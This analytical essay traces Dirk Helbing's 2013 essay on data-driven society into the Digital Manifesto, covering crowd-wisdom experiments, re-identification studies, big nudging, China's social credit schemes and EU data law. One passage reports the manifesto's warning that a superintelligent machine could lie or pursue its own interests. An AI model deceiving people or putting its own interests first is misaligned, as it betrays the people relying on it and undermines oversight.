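Helbing compares people under a super-intelligent institution to children who always do what their parents ask, and so never learn to make decisions or go their own way. Most adults have learned to do this, but they can forget how. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 28 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22 per cent after they had got used to it. This suggests that a person can lose the ability to judge by relying on good advice. However, the study concerns one narrow skill, and it only compared periods before and after, so something else may have changed.

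A defender of the all-knowing authority could answer that people don't need a skill if the machine will always have it. The disagreement is then moral, because Helbing thinks people should be responsible for their own lives however good the technology becomes. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a similar argument about politics. Even an AI that predicted every consequence correctly would lack legitimacy if it imposed outcomes on people who had not agreed to them through public debate, because every goal it might pursue favours some values over others.

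Helbing argues that people need privacy because they can meet thousands of public expectations every day only if they also have a protected space where they are free of them. He adds that we would have far more conflicts if we knew what others secretly thought of us, which is plausible, though he offers no evidence. His best example is the secret ballot, which lets people vote against the powerful without fear and makes bribery risky because the buyer can't check the vote. An authority with enough data could weaken that protection by guessing most votes, without opening any ballots or changing the electoral law.

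### Does diversity make crowds wiser?

In the essay, Helbing says that online recommendations undermine the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many independent guesses to average out close to the truth. Two years earlier, he had tested a similar idea with Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and Frank Schweitzer in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students sat in groups of twelve, guessed five times for each question, and earned money for accuracy. Between guesses, some saw the group's average, some saw everybody's guesses, and some saw neither.

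When students saw the others' guesses, their own guesses moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not get significantly better. The true answer often ended up near the edge of the range of guesses or outside it, so the group's agreement would have misled anyone who consulted it. The students also became more confident.

The psychologist Simon Farrell replied in the same year that individual students had become more accurate on average. Both findings can be true, because of an exact relationship:

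(crowd's error)² = average of (each person's error)² − variance of the guesses.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 60, 80 and 160. Their average is exactly right. If they talk and change their guesses to 90, 95 and 115, each of them is closer to the truth, but their average is still 100. The formula also shows that diversity isn't valuable in itself. Wild guesses increase the variance, but they increase the individual errors at least as much unless they err in the opposite direction from the other guesses.

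*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, 2017) fits Helbing's worry about central influence better than his own experiment does. Participants revised their guesses after seeing those of their contacts in a network. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the groups became more accurate. When one person was connected to everybody else, the result depended on that person, and the group could easily become less accurate. A recommendation system that millions of people use has a similarly central position, so it carries a similar risk.

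Neither experiment provides much evidence about innovation or recovery from shocks, and the essay gives none. Helbing relies instead on a comparison with biodiversity. This is reasonable, because a society that has tried many approaches is more likely to have a solution ready when conditions change. In a 2021 post on the FuturICT blog, he added that a model built on past data will miss an economy that nobody has tried yet. But people also copy each other without an authority telling them to, as the Zurich students did, so removing central control would not be enough to protect diversity.

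### Why fear something that cannot work?

When Helbing says an all-knowing authority "cannot work", he means that it cannot run society well. It could still do great harm, so warning about it makes sense, though Helbing doesn't discuss this directly. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of 16 million. It could not make the economy function or save the state, but it ruined many people's careers and friendships before the state collapsed.

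Control of this kind also takes far less computation. Finding one critic in a file of 80 million people takes at most 80 million look-ups, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Each extra person adds only one look-up, whereas each extra junction doubles the planner's work. The rapid growth in combinations that prevents perfect planning therefore doesn't prevent a secret police from finding critics.

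Helbing's argument about unequal information fits better here than where he put it. An authority that knew more than its citizens could make better decisions if it wanted to help them, but if it wanted to exploit them, they would have little chance of noticing. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) argue in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* that centralised information makes it easier to centralise authority, and that inequality and corruption can follow.

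Failure may even make such an authority more dangerous. If only a very simple society can be run from the top, rulers who insist on running everything have a reason to simplify society by discouraging whatever their models handle badly.

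## What did the essay propose, and what did the Digital Manifesto make of it?

Helbing's alternative to an all-knowing authority starts with making large amounts of data open to everybody. He likens companies without access to each other's data to people who each own a few words of the language and have to pay to use the rest. Copying data costs almost nothing, so sharing them need not leave anyone with less.

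Helbing adds that "the producers of data must be adequately compensated", but he doesn't explain who the producers are or who would pay them. When a phone records where its owner goes, the producer could be the owner, the phone company or both. In 2015 he cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that open data could be worth $3 trillion to $5 trillion a year, which he put at about $700 for every person on Earth. The $700 comes from the top of the range, and the bottom gives little more than $400. The estimate is of the benefit to the whole economy, and nobody had offered to pay that amount out.

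Users would also control the algorithms that recommend books, films and opinions to them. In the essay, Helbing only asks why they can't do so already. Two years later he had a rough design that would let people build, share and swap filters, including one for the most controversial items and one called "Surprise me!"

In Helbing's "participatory market society", projects that citizens set up themselves would largely run the economy and politics. Online platforms would help citizens find partners and make their own products, for example with 3D printers, and such projects might increasingly replace companies, parties and institutions. Wikipedia and open-source software show that volunteers can build very large things this way. But it is hard to see a loose project running a hospital or paying pensions for fifty years, and the essay doesn't explain how one could.

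The last proposal, Global Systems Science, was carried over from FuturICT and would study how technology, the economy, society and the environment affect each other. Helbing thinks managing such systems requires a suitable design, feedback that supports the behaviour people want, and short-term forecasts, which need "plenty of reliable real-time data". Much of that data would have to be about people, and he also wants to protect their privacy.

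### Four points on a map

The essay's reading list shows how hard it is to have both. Under the heading "Difficulty to anonymize data", Helbing links to a report on researchers who had identified some supposedly anonymous Netflix users, and to *Unique in the Crowd*, a study of mobile phone records published two days before his blog post.

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues had obtained fifteen months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people in a small European country. The records showed only which antenna had handled each call or text and in which hour, without names. The researchers picked a few of these points at random from one person's record and counted how many other people's records contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95 per cent of people, and two were enough for more than half.

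Making the data coarser helped surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so records ten times coarser would still be about four-fifths as likely to be unique (10<sup>−1/10</sup> ≈ 0.79).

Even when a record is unique, identifying the person requires another source that shows where they were on a few occasions, perhaps photos posted online. But open data would supply more such sources. Publishing only the number of people in each area is safer, though not completely safe. In 2017 Fengli Xu and colleagues reconstructed individual movements from such totals with an accuracy of 73 to 91 per cent.

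Helbing therefore had the evidence against fully open data, but he never discusses it in the essay. One item on the list points to a possible solution, HP software that was supposed to personalise advertisements without revealing personal data to companies.

### From open data to personal data

He began to address the problem that July, a few weeks after the first Snowden reports. In *From Technology-Driven Society to Socially Oriented Technology*, subtitled "Alternatives to Surveillance", Helbing (2013) proposed that people should own the data about them, decide how it is used and share in the profits. He also conceded that "not all data would have to be open", a qualification the essay had left out.

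In the introduction to *Thinking Ahead*, first posted in September 2014, Helbing warned that shoppers in the "wrong neighborhood" may pay more, and that mass surveillance undermines the presumption of innocence by treating everyone as a potential suspect. His 2015 article in the Swiss law journal *Jusletter IT* recommended personal data stores, through which people could manage who uses their data. In the same article, Helbing wrote that after production and driving, "the automation of society is next", a slogan that reappeared in the manifesto.

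By November 2015, ETH Zürich's press release *The battle for informational self-determination* (2015) had shortened "participatory market society" to "digital democracy". The new name leaves out the market and puts politics first, as the manifesto does.

### Nine authors and two languages

The German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* published the Digital Manifesto in 2015 as *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur* ("Digital democracy instead of data dictatorship"). It probably appeared online in mid-November. *Fukushima der künstlichen Intelligenz*, an interview with the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, dates it to the same time as *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a discussion paper on the risks of AI that Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) released on 12 November. Scientific American published the English version, *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*, on 25 February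 2017, according to a reprint in a book that Helbing edited (Helbing, Frey and colleagues, 2019).

Helbing's co-authors on the Digital Manifesto were the economist Bruno Frey, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the biologist Ernst Hafen, the historian of science Michael Hagner, the lawyer and AI entrepreneur Yvonne Hofstetter, the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven, the computer scientist Roberto Zicari, and the international relations scholar Andrej Zwitter. Van den Hoven had already written with Helbing about the ethics of FuturICT.

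The English version adapts the German text, an appeal to Europeans, for readers anywhere. In the German version, *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) warned that one search engine had about 90 per cent of the European market, so that Silicon Valley could more or less steer Europe by remote control. The English version refers instead to "many countries" and adds social media platforms. In a list of hacked institutions, the NSA replaces the German parliament.

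A lot of the essay survives in the manifesto, usually in a stronger form:

| Theme | Essay (2013) | Manifesto (English text, 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | A "benevolent dictator" has always failed | A "wise king" with data would fail too |
| Knowledge of us | Better than our friends and families have | Possibly better than we have ourselves |
| Traffic lights | Too complex for supercomputers to optimise | An example of local control doing better |
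| Social diversity | Needs protection, like biodiversity | As important as biodiversity; its loss can lead to war |
| Filters | Users should determine the algorithms | One of ten principles |
| Data | Open to all, with producers paid | Personal data under each person's control; other data increasingly open |

The last row shows the most important change. The manifesto calls for a legal right to a copy of the data that others hold about us. Companies would have to send these copies automatically, in a standard format, to a personal data store, where each person would decide who may use the data, for what and for how long. Governments and industry would still open up other data, perhaps in return for tax cuts.

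This removes the direct contradiction in the essay, because data about people no longer have to be open, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Somebody who shares their genome also reveals part of their relatives' genomes, and people who agree to share their movement records can still be easily identified from them. People may also approve requests without reading them. The nine authors call agreeing to a hundred pages of terms with a single click "woefully inadequate", and suggest AI assistants to help people decide.

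Not all of this came from the essay, or even from Helbing. The right to a copy appears in a separate box signed by Hafen, who had proposed cooperatives for health data in 2014. Citizens would own these cooperatives and decide whether medical researchers could use their records. Frey contributed a box on federalism and referendums, which made the odd but interesting suggestion that every official body should have a devil's advocate. The main text carries all nine names. Much of it repeats Helbing's earlier articles, so he probably supplied a large part, but nobody outside the group can say how much.

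The manifesto also discusses superintelligence, which the essay mentioned only briefly. The authors expected computers to surpass people in almost all areas between 2020 and 2060. They warned that a superintelligent machine could make mistakes, lie, pursue its own interests or be manipulated. In the essay, Helbing had mainly feared the people who would own such a machine. A machine with its own interests is a different danger, and decentralising data would not obviously prevent it.

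The Digital Manifesto also adds legal arguments. It compares personalised manipulation to advertising, which sellers must label and which may not use subliminal tricks. It says personalised prices may break competition and anti-discrimination rules. Researchers need consent and ethical approval for even harmless experiments on people, it argues, yet Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had experimented on their users without asking them. This last argument is the strongest, because both companies had admitted to the experiments.

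### Is big nudging really nudging?

The Digital Manifesto's main new target is "big nudging", the use of large stores of personal data to steer each person's choices with tailored prompts. The manifesto describes it as a digital sceptre with which governments could rule without involving citizens in democratic decisions. In a box he wrote for the manifesto, Helbing compares big nudging to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's conditioning of rats and pigeons, and counts personalised prices among its rewards and punishments.

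Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*, meant something narrower. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Enrolling employees in a pension plan they can easily leave is a nudge, but charging more for undesirable clicks or using a score to decide who gets a visa is not. Helbing's objections to prices and scores may be right, but they don't count against nudging as its defenders understand it.

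Defenders of nudging argue that some influence is unavoidable, since a canteen has to put some food first and a form has to have some default. Thaler and Sunstein also hold that a government should use only nudges it would be willing to defend in public, which rules out the hidden steering of elections that the Digital Manifesto warns about. When Lucia Reisch and Sunstein surveyed six European countries, majorities supported most of the nudges they described but not subliminal advertising in cinemas, which suggests that most people do not see ordinary nudges as an attack on their freedom.

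Gigerenzer disagrees with nudging more deeply. In his box he argues that people can learn to handle risks and digital media, just as most people learned to read even though sceptics had said they never would. He would rather spend money on teaching people than on steering them. Teaching and steering can be combined, however. His own example is a doctoral student who learned to open his email only three times a day, which involves changing one's surroundings as much as gaining knowledge.

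Helbing also claims that 90 countries use nudging and that it has not reduced society's problems, because the climate is still warming and terrorism is on the rise. This is a bad test, because nudges such as better-designed forms are not meant to stop terrorism. A better test is a 2022 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos of 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what was wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points, partly because successful trials are more likely to be published. Ordinary nudging is cheap and sometimes useful, but it is not the "digital magic wand" described in the manifesto.

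Personalised nudging could be stronger. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls it "hypernudging" because the system tracks how each person responds and keeps adjusting. Mein (2025) builds on her idea, suggesting that such feedback can shape people's basic intentions, and so their identity, as well as what they do next. That would be much worse than nudging someone's choice of food, but experiments on personalised persuasion have so far found mostly small effects.

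Helbing writes that a government that wanted to use big nudging anyway would need solid evidence, transparency, ethical review and democratic control, and that the people affected should have the last word. He also accepts Thaler's favourite example, a satnav, because drivers choose the destination and can switch the device off.

### Alarming or alarmist?

Computer scientists gave the manifesto a mixed reception. Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht, writing in FIfF-Kommunikation (2015), the magazine of a German association for socially responsible computing, called it valuable and important, but found it too disjointed to reach readers new to the subject and not biting enough. The AI researcher Tarek Besold (2017), in *Wider Vernunft und besseres Wissen?*, called it alarmist rather than alarming and said that this harmed its cause. Weikum (2017), in *Eine Ethik für Nerds*, stressed the benefits of machine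 learning and suggested considering a public-service internet, along the lines of public broadcasting.

Besold's charge fits at least some of the numbers. The manifesto predicts that within ten years the amount of data will double every twelve hours. At that rate it would double 730 times in a year and grow by a factor of about 10<sup>220</sup>, whereas the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The mistake was in the German version and was still in the English one more than a year later.

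The examples are one-sided as well. The Digital Manifesto points out that some people developed narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, after being vaccinated against swine flu, and concludes that it was fortunate more people weren't vaccinated. It doesn't mention how many people the vaccine protected. Its general point, that a government can be wrong about what is good for people, is sound and didn't need this example.

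### The score that China never had

The manifesto's most influential mistake was its claim that every Chinese citizen would receive a "Citizen Score", based on their clicks, political conduct and friends, that would determine their loans, jobs and travel visas. A box on China describes this as already under way, with "a one-dimensional ranking scale" for everyone.

China has no such national score. The government's 2014 plan for a "social credit system" covered many separate schemes, and much of it was about making companies pay their debts and follow regulations. Western reports confused it with Sesame Credit, a commercial score from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, which customers could use to rent things without a deposit. Vincent Brussee, who studied the system for the Berlin research institute MERICS, explained in 2022 that it relied mainly on blacklists and paperwork and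 used little of the advanced technology that foreigners imagined.

Some cities did give their residents points. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, people started with 1,000 points and could gain more by volunteering or lose them for traffic offences. But these schemes differed from place to place, many had little effect on daily life, and the central government later restricted the penalties local officials could attach to them. Beijing issued new guidelines in March 2025 that developed the system further but did not introduce a single score for citizens.

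The blacklists are real and can be harsh. People who ignore a court order to pay a debt are barred from buying plane or high-speed train tickets and from sending their children to expensive private schools. The school ban comes close to the "clan liability" that the Digital Manifesto warned of. China also watches its citizens closely by other means, above all in Xinjiang. The manifesto was right that a state could use data to punish people across many areas of life, but it described scattered schemes as a single system. It also objects less to ratings in general than the China box suggests, since it recommends "sophisticated reputation systems", though with several criteria and for judging information.

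### Which demands became law

Several of the demands are now law in the European Union, though not necessarily because of the manifesto. In January 2012, before Helbing wrote the essay, the European Commission had already proposed a right to move one's data from one company to another. People still remember the manifesto, at least in Germany, where acatech (2026), the national academy of engineering, cites it alongside later appeals such as the Contract for the Web.

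Hafen's right to a copy has largely existed since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect. People can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and can often get a machine-readable version of the data they provided. They still have to ask, whereas the manifesto wanted companies to send everything automatically.

Users have also gained some control over recommendations. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the largest platforms and search engines must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. This lets users choose between the company's algorithms, but not bring their own. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling, after the apps had kept switching them back, and Meta appealed.

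The same law opens platform data to researchers, whereas Helbing had wanted in 2013 to open it to everybody. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. They must show that they can keep the data secure. This arrangement is close to the manifesto's idea of scientific institutions as trustees, and it addresses the re-identification problem more seriously than the essay did. In December 2025 the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

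The AI Act has banned some social scoring since 2 February 2025. Governments and companies may not use AI to rate people over time by their behaviour or personality if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to bad treatment out of proportion to what they did. A bank may still score borrowers on their finances. The act also bans AI that uses subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Much of what Helbing calls big nudging therefore remains legal.
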